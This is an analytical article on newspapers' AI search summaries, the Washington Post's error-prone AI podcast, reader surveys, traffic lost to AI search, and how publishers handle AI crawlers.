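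The Times's page doesn't have this problem, because its readers have already typed a query when the summary appears. But its usage is harder to interpret, because Times readers in the test group get a summary automatically, whereas someone who clicks on a DeeperDive question has chosen to get an AI answer. Even if the page had shown millions of summaries, the Times couldn't tell from that number whether readers wanted them.

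The audience for site search may also be small. In the spring of 2024, one news publisher told Digiday that its search was "not a widely-used function", and gave this as a reason to try AI there first. In the same article, *Publishers give on-site search a long-needed upgrade*, an executive at another company said that subscribers had barely used its new search chatbot, but that those who did clicked through to articles at a very high rate.

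One would expect even a mediocre tool to get high click rates from a few users, because the first people to try a search chatbot are likely to be the most devoted readers, who would have clicked on plenty of articles anyway. The same applies to Chiles's remark that people who use DeeperDive spend more time on the site. People who want to know more about a story will stay longer and ask more questions, whether or not the answers are good.

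Taboola's *The GenAI Answer Engine Built for Publishers* advertises a 21% click-through rate from DeeperDive's answers to the publisher's articles. Even if that is right, readers don't click through to an article from about four out of five answers. Some of those readers will have got what they needed, and others will have given up or spotted a mistake, but the click rate doesn't show how many are in each group.

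Publishers have worried from the start that people might read AI answers instead of articles. Vineet Khosla, the Post's chief technology officer, told Axios in 2024 that the company was "definitely watching the metrics" but wasn't concerned. His team had found that younger readers often use summaries to decide whether to read on. The Post doesn't seem to have published the metrics since.

A comparison with similar readers who got only links is still needed. The Times is well placed to make one because only some of its visitors see the new page. If it assigned them at random, it could compare how many articles the two groups opened, how often they repeated a search, and how many came back the next week. The results would be far more informative than any figure in the table.

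### What the Financial Times learned from its subscribers

Ask FT is probably the best guide to how Times subscribers might behave, because its users pay for the newspaper and came with something to look up. The FT built it after finding that business subscribers struggled to quickly find the particular sources or data points they wanted. Times employees made a similar complaint about their own search.

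Jayne says 75% of people in the trial found the tool helpful. Nick Fallon, who runs FT Professional, told Digiday testers had rated over 75% of its responses as useful. These are different measurements, because a tool could help 75% of its users and still give each of them many useless answers. Neither executive gave the number of ratings, and people who rate answers may not be typical users.

In the trial, 70% of the testers tried Ask FT within a day, but Jayne says that few people beyond some "power users" made a habit of it. Testers could reach it only through a link in an email, so the FT planned to build it into the pages where people were already reading. A search summary already appears on a page that readers are using.

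FT Strategies' *Ask FT*, written a year after the launch, says that Ask FT's users look into the sources and refine their questions, while users of other AI search tools tend to take answers at face value. This would matter a lot to the Times if its readers did the same. The article gives no figures for this, although Jayne had said that the FT tracks whether people read the cited articles. FT Strategies is the newspaper's consulting business and helps other publishers build chatbots.

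The claim is still believable for these readers. Most of them work in finance, consulting and law, and use Ask FT to prepare for client meetings or write reports. A wrong figure could embarrass them in front of a client, so they have good reason to check it. A Times subscriber looking up a fact for a casual conversation has much less reason to open the article.

### The Washington Post's AI podcast

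The Post had a much worse experience with audio. On 10 December 2025 it released "Your Personal Podcast" to registered users of its app. The software picked about four stories based on what the user had read and listened to, and two AI voices discussed them for four to eight minutes. Listeners could change the topics, length and hosts. In Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners*, Bailey Kattleman, the Post's head of product and design, said the aim was to reach a younger and more diverse audience. The company would judge success by how often people came back.

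Kattleman told NPR that the system used one language model to turn each story into a short script and another to check the script for accuracy (Chappell, 2025, *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI*). The product team also had a scoring system that covered accuracy, attribution, tone of voice and how engaging the result was.

Errors appeared in the Washington Post's AI-generated podcast within two days. Four people at the Post described them to Tani for *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (2025). Some were only mispronunciations, but others were invented or misattributed quotes, or a source's opinion presented as the Post's own position. Tani doesn't reproduce the false quotes, so outsiders can't compare them with the original articles. But Karen Pensiero, the Post's head of standards, acknowledged the errors in a message to staff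 and called them "frustrating for all of us". Another editor was astonished that the Post had released the podcast at all, and wrote that a serious newspaper would pull it immediately.

Three days later, *'Iterate through'* (Tani, 2025) reported that the Post had tested the scripts internally before the release and knew they were bad. Staff marked each script as publishable or not, and between 68% and 84% failed in each of three rounds. The company's review concluded that more small changes to the instructions were unlikely to help much and might add new risks. The product review team still recommended releasing the podcast. It proposed to keep working with the newsroom on the problems and to label the podcast as unfinished and liable to make mistakes.

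Testers had been told to fail a script whenever they were in doubt, and a script could fail for reasons other than a false statement, so the failure rates aren't error rates. Tani also doesn't make clear whether testers rated whole episodes or individual stories. If they rated whole episodes of four stories, and each story failed independently, a 68% failure rate would mean that about 25% of stories failed (1 − 0.32^¼), and an 84% rate would mean about 37%. Even those lower rates would be terrible for a newspaper. If they rated each story separately, nearly every episode would have contained at least one story that failed.

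The Post defended the release as normal product development. A spokesperson told Tani that digital products go through research, design and a beta stage, and launch fully only if customers like them. This process works less well for news than for a new button or page layout, because a listener who hears a made-up quote during the beta has still been misinformed. The union at the Post made a similar point to NPR, asking why the newspaper, which issues a correction when an article is wrong, would support technology "held to a different, lower standard."

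It isn't clear what became of the podcast, because two sources disagree and neither is strong enough to settle the question. The Post kept it running after the first reports, with a note in the app advising listeners to "verify information" against the original stories. McQuarrie (2026), in *Your Personal Podcast Delivers News to Younger Audiences*, described it as available in June 2026, but that short item relies on the Post's help page and Digiday's launch story. Museum of Failure's *Washington Post AI podcasts* says the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, ended all the paper's podcasts, human and AI, in a restructuring.

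### Why a podcast is riskier than a search summary

The podcast is an alarming precedent for the Times, but turning news articles into several minutes of casual conversation between two hosts is harder than summarizing them on a search page. Hosts react to the news and explain what it means, so a model that imitates them will produce commentary even if nobody asks for it. A summary of a few sentences has less room for commentary, and its designers can tell the model to stay close to the wording of the articles.

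Audio is also harder to check. A reader can see quotation marks and click a link beside the sentence, whereas a listener would have to stop, find the article and look for the quote. The Post's advice to verify information was therefore not very practical, though it makes more sense on a page that shows excerpts and links.

The podcast's task was easier in one respect, because it began with articles the software had already selected. Most were from that day's news, so the podcast was less likely to combine an old story with a new one. The invented quotes were writing errors, and they got past a model meant to catch them.

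The Post's experience is more useful for judging management than for estimating the error rate of the Times's summaries. The Post tested its product, got poor results and released it with a warning. Nobody outside the Times knows whether it ran similar tests on its search page, what the results were, or whether it set a failure rate at which it would have stopped the release.

### What readers say in surveys

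In the August 2025 survey by Pew Research Center, only one in five Americans who had seen AI summaries in search results found them extremely or very useful, and 6% trusted them a lot. Many of the other 94% may have trusted them somewhat. The survey covered general search engines, and a reader could reasonably trust a summary of Times articles more.

In a 2025 survey of nearly 100,000 people in many countries, the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford found that 27% were interested in AI summaries of news articles and 18% in news chatbots. The largest group, 34%, wanted none of the AI options listed or didn't know. Amy Ross Arguedas, one of the researchers, told CJR that the industry's interest didn't match the audience's. In another of the institute's surveys, 56% of publishers were considering such tools. It is mildly encouraging for the Times that people were more interested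 in summaries than in chatbots.

The Reuters Institute's 2026 report found that about 10% of people use chatbots for news every week, up three percentage points in a year. MediaPost gives the share as 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Asking follow-up questions was the most common use in 33 of the 45 markets where the institute asked about this, though summaries came first in Canada and the UK. A page that gives a summary but takes no follow-up questions would not support the most common use in most of those markets.

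*Digital News Report 2026. Episode 4*, a Reuters Institute podcast about the report's findings, says that trust in chatbot news is low among the public but quite high among people who use chatbots for news. Countries with more trust also have more use. Some people probably come to trust AI news after trying it, but people who trusted it from the start are also more likely to use it, and those who had a bad experience may have stopped. A survey taken at a single moment can't separate these explanations.

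High trust isn't always good, either. Half of the Americans who get news from chatbots say they at least sometimes see information there that they believe is inaccurate, according to Pew research that Straight Arrow cites. They still use the chatbots, perhaps because they think a quick answer is worth an occasional mistake, or because they check the answers that matter.

Few chatbot users seem to check the original sources often. Arc XP's *Publishers Are Losing Their Readers to AI* (2026) reports that in the 2026 Reuters Institute survey, only 4% of people who use chatbots said they always or often click through to the original news sources, compared with 19% for search. Straight Arrow reported the 4% as the share who click at all, which is a much stronger claim, because the figure excludes people who click only now and then. Respondents may also misremember how often they click.

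The 4% and Taboola's 21% are compatible because the Reuters Institute counted people who say they often click links in any chatbot, while Taboola counted answers on news sites that led to a click. People already on a newspaper's website may also be more willing to open another of its articles than people using ChatGPT. Both figures suggest that readers don't click on anything after most AI answers, so a mistake in an answer will usually go uncorrected, even with a link beside it.

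### Does an AI label lower trust?

Research gives publishers a commercial reason to hesitate before labelling AI text. In *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"* (2025), Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon showed Americans real AI-generated news articles with and without a label. On average, people found the labelled news less trustworthy, even though they didn't rate the articles themselves as less accurate or fair.

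The effect was concentrated among people who knew more about how journalism works and already trusted the news, and so had more trust to lose. This finding is the most relevant to the Times because people who pay for a newspaper are likely to fit that description. They may value the paper because they believe that editors check everything in it, and they learn from the label that this is no longer true.

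Toff and Simon also found that the loss of trust mostly disappeared when the article listed the sources used to generate it. The Times's page already links to its articles, so an AI label might reduce trust less than the average result implies. The experiment tested whole articles from a news outlet, though, and readers may expect less of a few sentences on a search page.

Mentioning human review might also help. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi ran two experiments with almost 5,000 people in the US and UK. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether it was true or false, and even if a person had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Altay and Gilardi traced the effect to people's assumption that AI had written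 the whole headline without human supervision.

When a journalist has edited the text, a publisher can correct that assumption by saying so. The Times can't do this for its search summaries, because the assumption is right. It could truthfully tell readers that the summary draws only on Times articles and that editors check a sample, if they do. But a trusting subscriber would most want to know that no editor has read the summary they are reading, and that disclosure is also the most likely to put them off.

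## Why is the paper changing its search now?

The New York Times says it wants the new page to make search work better. Observers have suggested commercial reasons as well. Visits to news sites are falling as Google and other companies answer more questions themselves, and in the spring of 2026 the Times added fewer subscribers than analysts expected. Site search can do little about the lost traffic, because it reaches only people who are already on the site. If the page helps the business, it will probably do so by keeping existing subscribers.

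### Stated and inferred reasons

The stated reason is believable on its own, since a newspaper with a poor search page would want to improve it. Tani called the search feature "troubled" and described the Times as catching up with tools that many websites, apps and inboxes already have. Several employees also wanted the change.

The Next Web wrote that the Times also had a commercial reason to want readers to stay longer, and pointed to its weak subscriber growth in the second quarter. This is the site's inference, and it quotes nobody at the Times to support it. The dates don't fit very well either. Management told the Guild about the test in July, only weeks after the quarter ended, so the company had probably started planning the page before even its executives saw the subscriber numbers.

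Pressure from outside search engines is a more plausible influence, though it wasn't new in the summer of 2026. In November 2025 the chief executive, Meredith Kopit Levien, told investors that big technology companies were causing "less and less traffic for publishers", according to Digiday's *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings*. This pressure might explain why the Times wants a better site search, but not why it waited until 2026. The timing may have more to do with the company's experience with AI summaries, which it had been building for its staff and for Wirecutter since at least 2025.

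### The fall in visits

US traffic to top news sites peaked at about 68 million visits in November 2024 and fell 30% to 47.6 million in August 2026. These are estimates from Similarweb, a web analytics company, published by Axios in September in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026).

These figures count visits of every kind, including from people who type in a newspaper's address or follow a link from social media, so they don't show how many were search referrals (clicks from search results). The chart's description doesn't name the sites or give the period the visits cover. A combined monthly total would surely be higher, since USA Today's owner alone claims a far larger monthly audience. The figures are more likely a daily total or an average for each site. The 30% drop doesn't depend on this, as long as Similarweb counted the same way throughout.

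The choice of months matters more, because November 2024 had a presidential election and was the highest point on the chart, so traffic would have fallen afterwards even without AI. Comparing August 2026 with August 2024 would be fairer. Flynn and Fischer blame technology companies for moving people from search and social sites to AI interfaces, which is probably part of the explanation. But the totals don't show how much of the drop came from that, how much from a quieter news month, and how much from readers moving to newspapers' apps, which web traffic figures don't count.

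Individual publishers have released figures for search alone. At People Inc., the magazine company formerly called Dotdash Meredith, Google's share of traffic had fallen from 54% to 24% by the third quarter of 2025. If total traffic stayed level, visits from Google fell by about 56%. If only the traffic from other sources stayed level, they fell by about 73%.

People Inc. may not be typical, since Digiday described it as the most open of the publishers about how Google's AI Overviews had hurt it. USA Today Co. and Ziff Davis, another large online publisher, reported small traffic increases in the same round of earnings.

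### Google's 2026 redesign

Google's design choices matter to newspapers because 63% of US adults at least sometimes get news through search engines, according to Pew Research Center. For decades, Google answered queries mainly with a list of links, and people had to leave Google to read anything at length. AI Overviews put a summary on the results page, so some people no longer needed to visit the linked sites.

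The interactive interface that Google announced in May 2026 goes further by making it more natural to ask another question than to choose a link. A person might ask about a new tariff, then which goods it covers, then when it starts, without visiting a news site. Under the older design, each of those questions would have given a publisher another chance to get a click.

Google is also adding new kinds of advertising, including interactive ads with AI features. These let it earn money from people who stay in the conversation, so it has less commercial need to send them elsewhere. But it hasn't removed links, and the redesign affects only some queries.

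### Will Google keep sending readers?

Publishers' worst fear is that Google Search will stop sending people to other websites, a moment Nilay Patel of the technology site The Verge named "Google Zero," as CJR explained in May 2025. In *Google may buy publishers time* (2026), David Buttle, a commentator on the publishing industry, argues that Google will probably remain an important source of traffic for years.

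Buttle's main evidence is a 2026 survey by the consultancy DJB Strategies and the polling company Ipsos for the AOP, a trade body for online publishers. It covered the types of search that matter most to UK publishers and asked people whether they would click on a news or media link in different kinds of results. With ordinary Google results and no AI summary, 41% said they would click on at least one. The share was 37% for AI Mode, Google's conversational search, and 26% for ChatGPT. A complete switch from ordinary results to AI Mode would therefore cut the share by about a tenth, and a complete switch to ChatGPT would cut it by more than a third.

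If those numbers are right, publishers should care a great deal about which company wins in AI search. Buttle still criticizes Google, describing its remaining exchange of content for traffic as "substantially degraded". He advises publishers to use the extra time to become less dependent on Google.

But the survey recorded what people said they would do, and most people probably overestimate how often they click. Counting people who would click on "at least one" link also hides some losses, because someone who used to open three articles and now opens one still counts. And the 41% is for a results page with no AI summary, but many people now see a summary.

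Figures based on traffic look much worse. In February 2025, TollBit, a marketplace where AI companies can pay publishers for content, reported that AI search bots sent 95.7% less click-through traffic than traditional Google searches, or about 43 clicks for every 1,000 from Google. TollBit benefits if publishers seek payment instead of traffic, and its figure predates Google's redesign. Still, the figure fits the Reuters Institute's finding that few chatbot users regularly click through to news sources.

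The survey is probably right that Google sends publishers more readers than ChatGPT does, but its percentages look too high. An experiment that randomly showed or hid an AI summary for the same kinds of query, and recorded what people clicked, would give stronger evidence.

### The Times's finances

The Times admits that it is losing some traffic. In August 2026, Kopit Levien told investors that the company "isn't immune" but gave no figure for the loss (transcript of The New York Times Company's *Q2 2026 New York Times Co Earnings Call*, 2026). Kopit Levien said the long-term aim was to become "less reliant on the intermediaries", mostly by improving the company's apps, making more video and producing work that people seek out. Guaglione (*Media Briefing*, 2026) describes a similar shift at other publishers, from chasing a large audience to building a strong brand.

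The finance chief, Will Bardeen, said on the same call that most new subscriptions start "organically", as opposed to through marketing. Some of these subscribers may well have found the Times through Google, so his remark doesn't show how much the company depends on search.

Wirecutter is more exposed, because people often look for product advice on a search engine. Owen notes that AI is driving down its search traffic. The drop in visits hasn't yet meant less money, though, and Wirecutter's sales commissions helped the company's results in both the second and third quarters of 2026.

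In the second quarter, the Times Company made a profit of $93.4 million on revenue of $762.5 million, according to AP's *New York Times* (2026). Subscriptions brought in about $538 million, or 71% of revenue. Advertising brought in $149 million, just under 20%, and the rest came from commissions, licensing and other business. Digital advertising grew by 20.7%, which would be unlikely if the paper had a serious loss of readers.

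Subscriber growth was weaker. The Times added 280,000 digital-only subscribers, fewer than analysts' average estimate of about 295,000, according to Subscription Insider's *NY Times Adds 280,000 Digital-Only Subscribers as Gains Slow* (2026). The earlier figures in the table come from PPC Land's *New York Times digital ad revenue gains* (2026), and the latest come from Owen.

| Quarter | Digital-only subscribers added, after cancellations |
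|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 230,000 |
| Q3 2025 | 460,000 |
| Q4 2025 | 450,000 |
| Q1 2026 | 310,000 |
| Q2 2026 | 280,000 |
| Q3 2026 | 420,000 |

The shortfall was 15,000 subscribers, about 0.1% of the Times's 12.8 million digital-only subscribers at the time. The company also added more subscribers than in the same quarter of 2025. Investors seem to have worried more about the forecast than the shortfall. Katz (2026), in *New York Times Down 7.5% After Warning Subscription Revenue Will Slow*, linked the fall in the share price to the company's warning about the third quarter.

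The Times had forecast that digital subscription revenue would grow by 12% to 15%, after growth of 16.4% in the second quarter. Bardeen attributed part of the slowdown to the company's decision to put The Mini, its small daily crossword, behind a paywall in the third quarter of 2025. That brought in subscribers on cheaper plans and affected the comparison a year later. Digital subscription revenue grew by 14.6%, near the top of the forecast range.

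One slightly disappointing quarter seems unlikely to be the reason for a new search page. After the second quarter, the company needed to add about 275,000 subscribers a quarter to reach its 15 million target on time, roughly as many as it had added that quarter. After the third quarter, it needed only about 248,000. Editor and Publisher's *The New York Times adds 420,000 digital subscribers* describes the company as roughly on track.

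### Why subscriptions change the calculation

A site that depends on advertising earns money each time somebody opens a page. At People Inc., the loss of Google traffic reduced revenue from automatically sold ads. If a site like this answers a question on its own search page and the reader doesn't open the article, the site loses the revenue from that article's ads. It could put ads beside the summary, but those would have to replace the ads on several pages.

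A Times subscriber has already paid. The newspaper earns more if that person renews, and a search that quickly finds the right answer may be a reason to renew. We can write the effect on revenue as:

change in revenue = a × ΔV + s × ΔK

Here a is the advertising revenue from one article view, ΔV is the change in article views, s is what a subscriber pays in a quarter, and ΔK is the number of extra subscribers who stay for that quarter. The Times's digital subscriptions brought in $407.9 million from about 12.8 million people in the second quarter, so s is about $32.

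The other numbers here are invented. Suppose an article view earns 2 cents, and 8,000 searches used to lead to 6,400 article views but lead to 4,800 with summaries. The site loses 1,600 views, worth $32. A site with no subscribers would lose a quarter of its income from those searches. The Times would break even if one subscriber stayed for another three months because of the better search.

By the same arithmetic, one extra cancellation would double the loss. A subscriber who reads mostly summaries may wonder what the subscription is for, or cancel after finding a bad mistake in one. The Times also earned $114 million from digital advertising in the quarter, so it can't ignore lost page views altogether.

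The test may include people who don't subscribe, since Tani wrote only that the Times was showing the page to "visitors". A summary could be a free sample that persuades them to pay for the article, or it could give away the only fact they wanted. Kopit Levien told investors that the Times always tries to let people sample its work in a way that isn't "substitutional", meaning that the sample doesn't replace the original. She was answering a question about AI companies' products, but the Times now has to offer samples without replacing the articles on its own search page too.

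### What better site search could achieve

A better site search can't replace visitors who no longer arrive from search engines. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 300 of every 1,000 visits to a newspaper's site begin on a search engine and that people use the site's own search in 30. If a third of the search-engine visits disappear, the newspaper loses 100 visits. Even if the new page led to one more article view in each of the 30 visits with a site search, the newspaper would gain only 30 article views. The new page also wouldn't introduce the newspaper to new readers, whom a subscription business needs in order to grow.

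The new search could still keep some existing readers from going elsewhere. When a newspaper's search fails, readers are likely to try Google or ask a chatbot, which may answer from another publisher's reporting. Hirsch, the subscriber who searched for McGeorge Bundy and got the World Cup, had good reason to do that. Finding the right articles on the Times's site would make readers less likely to leave, and it would fit Kopit Levien's aim of relying less on intermediaries. But nobody at the Times has publicly given keeping readers as a reason for the test. Better ranking might also achieve most of the same benefit without summaries.

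Whether a summary replaces the article depends largely on what the reader is looking for. Someone who wants the death toll from a fire will probably stop reading once the summary gives it. Someone looking for a column they half remember needs the link and will scroll past the summary. For a broad subject, such as the history of a trade dispute, a summary may help a reader choose among dozens of articles and lead to more reading.

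Summaries would therefore reduce clicks most on simple factual questions. Those clicks may not be worth much, since a reader who opens a long article to find one number often leaves right away. But some of these readers would have noticed something else and kept reading, and the newspaper would lose that extra reading.

### How the Times could measure the effect

If readers who see summaries click through to fewer stories than those who get only excerpts and links, they are using the summaries in place of some articles. That could be good or bad for them, so the Times should look at clicks by type of query. A drop in clicks on factual questions would be unsurprising, but the Times would have more reason to worry if people also opened fewer investigations and long features.

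Repeat searches would help tell satisfied readers from frustrated ones. A reader who rewords a query a few seconds later probably didn't get what they wanted, while one who moves to a related subject may be exploring. If clicks fell, fewer reworded searches would probably mean the summaries were answering people's questions, while more would mean readers were getting neither a good answer nor an article.

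Time spent is easier to misread, because a good summary can shorten a visit by five minutes and a bad one can lengthen it by as much. The Times would learn more from how long people spend reading articles over the following weeks than from the length of a single visit.

Cancellations matter most for revenue, but they are the hardest to measure in a small test. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d in a share p, at the usual 5% significance level, a random comparison of the old page and the new one needs roughly this many subscribers in each group:

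n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

If 60% of readers click on a story with the old page, the Times would need only about 1,500 readers in each group to detect a fall to 55%. Cancellations are much rarer, and any change would probably be small. If 2% of subscribers cancel in a month, the Times would need about 314,000 in each group to detect a fall to 1.9%. These rates are invented, but the contrast between them is realistic. A test on 1% of the paper's subscribers could measure clicks within days but be too small to detect a change in cancellations worth millions of dollars a year.

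The Times could run the test for longer or include more people. Outsiders would struggle to see the results in its financial reports because, as Subscription Insider points out, the company doesn't disclose retention for each product. A change in total subscribers could just as easily come from a price rise, an election or a new crossword.

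## How are publishers separating human readers from AI crawlers?

Some publishers now check whether a visitor is a person or an AI crawler. People get the normal page, crawlers the publisher has approved get a stripped-down copy of the article, and other crawlers get nothing. Time magazine has gone furthest, while The Economist, USA Today Co. and the French newspaper Le Monde are running smaller experiments. None of the four appears to have published evidence that this approach makes money.

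The New York Times has concentrated on keeping AI crawlers out by blocking them and suing companies that it accuses of copying its articles anyway, though it has licensed its work to Amazon. Its search test is an AI product for people already on the site, and it doesn't conflict legally with the lawsuits.

### The older bargain

Search engines have always copied websites. A crawler stores the text of a page and follows its links to other pages, and the search engine builds its index from the copies. Publishers accepted this because the search results sent them readers, who might see an advertisement or subscribe.

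US courts have treated a site's silence as permission even when nobody signed a contract, including in a 2006 case against Google. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), its September brief in the case brought by the Times and other publishers, calls this an implied licence and claims the same permission for ChatGPT.

Answer engines copy the same pages but send back far fewer readers. The Tow Center's *Journalism Zero* (2025) points out that Perplexity, an AI search company, promised users they would not need to click on different links. ChatGPT's browsing tool also fetches pages while the user waits, a form of retrieval-augmented generation that draws on the open web. The publisher pays to serve the page even though the person who asked may never see it.

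Publishers have some bargaining power. When Meta blocked news in Australia in 2021, it could say it didn't need the content, but the Tow Center notes that companies promising fresh, reliable answers can't easily say the same.

### Identifying the visitor

Publishers can identify some crawlers by their user agent, a name that a program normally sends when it requests a web page. For example, OpenAI's program for fetching pages on a user's behalf is called ChatGPT-User. But a crawler can send the name of an ordinary browser instead. Publishers can also check the internet address a request comes from, since OpenAI and some other companies list the addresses their bots use.

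Under a newer standard, Web Bot Auth, bots sign their requests cryptographically. The bot's owner keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one, which the website uses to check the signature. *Building an open Agentic Internet*, by Galilee, Papper and Galloni, recommends the standard as the first step in dealing with AI visitors. The article is on the blog of Cloudflare, which sells tools for managing this traffic. Websites can use a signature to verify that a bot is what it claims to be, but the standard can't identify a bot that pretends to be a person and doesn't sign its requests.

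AI agents are harder to classify, because an agent may work for someone who has paid for the content. Galilee and colleagues warn publishers, "Block it and you block your customer." Digiday's *How Time and others are rebuilding parts of the web* reports that Le Monde is experimenting with ways to detect whether an agent is acting for a paying subscriber, but doesn't explain the method.

An agent could log in with the subscriber's account, but a publisher that allows this would probably need to limit how much the agent can fetch. A person might read ten articles in an evening, while an agent could read a thousand and pass them to somebody else.

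### Blocking the crawlers

The oldest way to turn a crawler away is robots.txt, a text file that lists the parts of a website that named crawlers should stay out of. It works only if the crawler obeys. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, who is also hearing the Times's case against OpenAI, dismissed Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act by ignoring robots.txt on the publisher's sites. The act, a US law, forbids getting around technological barriers to copyrighted work. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025), Stein found that Ziff Davis hadn't shown that its instructions were such a barrier. Sookman (2025), a lawyer's commentary, describes this as the first ruling on the question in an AI copyright case.

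A hard block is stronger because the publisher's server does not send the page. According to OpenAI's brief, the Times began hard-blocking ChatGPT-User in April 2024.

Most sites that block crawlers list the ones they don't want, so a new crawler can get in until somebody notices it. By August 2026, Time was instead blocking all AI bots by default, except those on an approved list. The drawback is that a useful new service can't read the site until Time adds it to the list.

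Blocking also matters in court. OpenAI argues that it could assume publishers consented because they knew about its browsing tool, knew how to block it and chose not to. It says the Times waited nearly a year to block the tool. The publishers reply that copyright is not an "opt out" system and that they objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). If OpenAI wins this point, a publisher could lose its claim over pages the tool copied before the publisher blocked it. Blocking by default, as Time does, would protect against that.

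Even a perfect block on AI crawlers protects only the publisher's own site. The Times and three other newspapers sued Brave, which makes a web browser and a search engine, on 2 November 2026. They accuse it of copying their articles into its search index and selling the text to AI companies. *New York Times and three papers sue Brave over AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in a test by the Times, Brave's service for developers returned 1,291 of the 1,295 words in one article. Brave had not yet answered the complaint. If the accusation is true, AI companies whose crawlers are blocked can still get a publisher's articles from a search engine that the publisher allowed in to attract readers.

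### A second page for machines

Time is converting all its pages to markdown and redirects approved bots to these copies. Markdown is plain text with a few symbols, such as a # before a heading or asterisks around a word for emphasis. A normal web page is written in HTML, which tells the browser how to display the text, and the file also carries menus, scripts and other code that a language model doesn't need. Mark Howard, Time's chief operating officer, told Digiday that the bots get the content and its metadata (details such as the author and date), while "we're routing all the humans to the full page experience".

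The marketplace TollBit makes the copies for Time. Its chief executive, Toshit Panigrahi, says that markdown cuts the number of tokens by 90% on average. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model processes, and AI companies' costs rise with the number they use.

TollBit sells the conversion, and its 90% figure seems to compare markdown with the whole HTML file. AI companies don't necessarily give a model the whole file. OpenAI's brief describes scripts that extract the readable text from HTML before training, and a company that did the same when answering questions would save much less than 90%. TollBit also says AI systems can fetch its pages in a quarter of a second, but it compares this with a slow case, a large HTML page that can take over a minute to scrape and process.

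TollBit also suggests that cleaner pages could reduce hallucinations, which is plausible, but Digiday reports no test of it. A clean copy that clearly gives the date, the columnist's name and any correction would help prevent several of the mistakes AI systems can make with a news archive. But the publisher would then have two copies to correct. If an editor fixes a death toll on the normal page and the markdown copy doesn't update, answer engines will keep repeating the old number, and readers of the site won't be able to see why.

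The Economist is trying agent-readable pages on a much smaller scale. It has started with marketing copy and sales material for business customers, which is already outside its paywall. Josh Muncke, who runs its generative AI work, says in Digiday's *The Economist prepares for a two‑track internet* that the company is preparing for "a world with two versions of the web". Business customers increasingly start by asking chatbots what to buy, so The Economist wants its sales pages to show up in the answers. It gives agents the same pitch as the glossy comparison pages people see, but written as plain questions and answers.

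Sales pages are a sensible place for a subscription publisher to start, because it loses nothing when a chatbot repeats them but might lose a subscriber when a chatbot repeats a paywalled article. Muncke says The Economist still has to decide which parts of its journalism should appear in these services.

Mike Reed, chief executive of USA Today Co., told investors on 6 August that the company has to format content "for humans and for machines". Guaglione (2026), in *USA Today Co. is reformatting content to attract more AI licensing deals*, reports that the company was testing markdown and other formats and collecting data on which bots visit its pages and why. Chiles said most of the work was in metadata and templates that readers wouldn't notice. She was looking for changes that would suit both people and machines, so USA Today Co. may end up with one better-organised page for both instead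 of a separate page for each.

Another large news publisher, which Digiday doesn't name, is testing WebMCP, a standard developed by Google and Microsoft. Unlike Markdown, which gives an agent text to read, WebMCP lets a website offer the agent a list of actions, each with a name, a description and the inputs it requires. A newspaper could offer an action called "search the archive" that takes a subject, a start date and an end date. The agent would fill these in and get the results directly, without having to find the search box on the page. According to Galilee and colleagues, the action runs inside the user's browsing session, so a subscriber's login would still apply.

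### Payment, visibility or pure cost

Money is one of two things publishers hope to get from the approved bots. A publisher can sign a licensing deal with an AI company, or charge for each page with a system such as x402, a payment standard that Cloudflare supports. Galilee and colleagues suggest that a site could charge a fraction of a cent each time an agent fetches a page.

A publisher would need many paid fetches to replace the advertising revenue from lost readers. In a hypothetical case where it earns 2 cents from advertising when a person opens an article and half a cent when an agent fetches it, four paid fetches would replace one lost reader. If AI companies paid for only one visit in ten, the publisher would need 40 visits. An AI company could also pay for an article once, keep a copy and use it to answer thousands of people. Galilee and colleagues say that a lot of bot traffic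 consists of fetching pages that haven't changed, but bot operators would have a good reason to stop this if they had to pay each time.

The second is visibility, meaning that AI answers mention and link to the publisher. Howard says this helps Time sell brands a service that shapes how they appear in AI answers. If that service includes sponsored articles, Time's stripped-down pages will need to keep the articles' advertising labels.

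Scott Messer, a consultant to publishers, doubts that most publishers should build any of this. He considers the work pure cost if it brings no clicks, advertising or payment. He told Digiday that a publisher should do it only if it believes being discovered and cited by AI systems has long-term value. He also doubts that advertisements influence bots, so a publisher can't count a crawler as a reader and bill the advertiser.

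Time has a product to sell, and USA Today Co. wants licensing deals. The executive testing WebMCP said it could make bots cheaper to serve, since they cost the publisher money when they load the full page designed for human readers. Alessandro De Zanche, another consultant, called optimising for agents "a defensive baseline" and said the alternative was "technical invisibility". But he added that agents help with discovery without building the trust that subscriptions and premium advertising depend on.

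These replies don't defeat Messer's objection, because he accepts that visibility may be worth something to some publishers. The argument about serving costs holds only for bots that a publisher has already decided to admit, since blocking the others is cheaper still. Time and USA Today Co. could settle this by reporting how much revenue their agent-readable pages bring in, but neither seems to have done so. Until they do, The Economist's limited experiment looks like the better model for a newspaper that depends on subscriptions.

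### Where the Times stands

The Times has spent more effort on lawsuits than on pages for machines, and it doesn't appear to have announced any such pages.

| Company | What the Times has done | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft | Sued in December 2023 | Both sides have asked the judge to decide without a trial; apparently no ruling yet |
| Amazon | Signed a licensing deal in May 2025 | Apparently still in force |
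| Perplexity | Sued in December 2025 | Perplexity has asked the judge to dismiss parts of the case; apparently no ruling yet |
| Brave | Sued in November 2026 | At an early stage |

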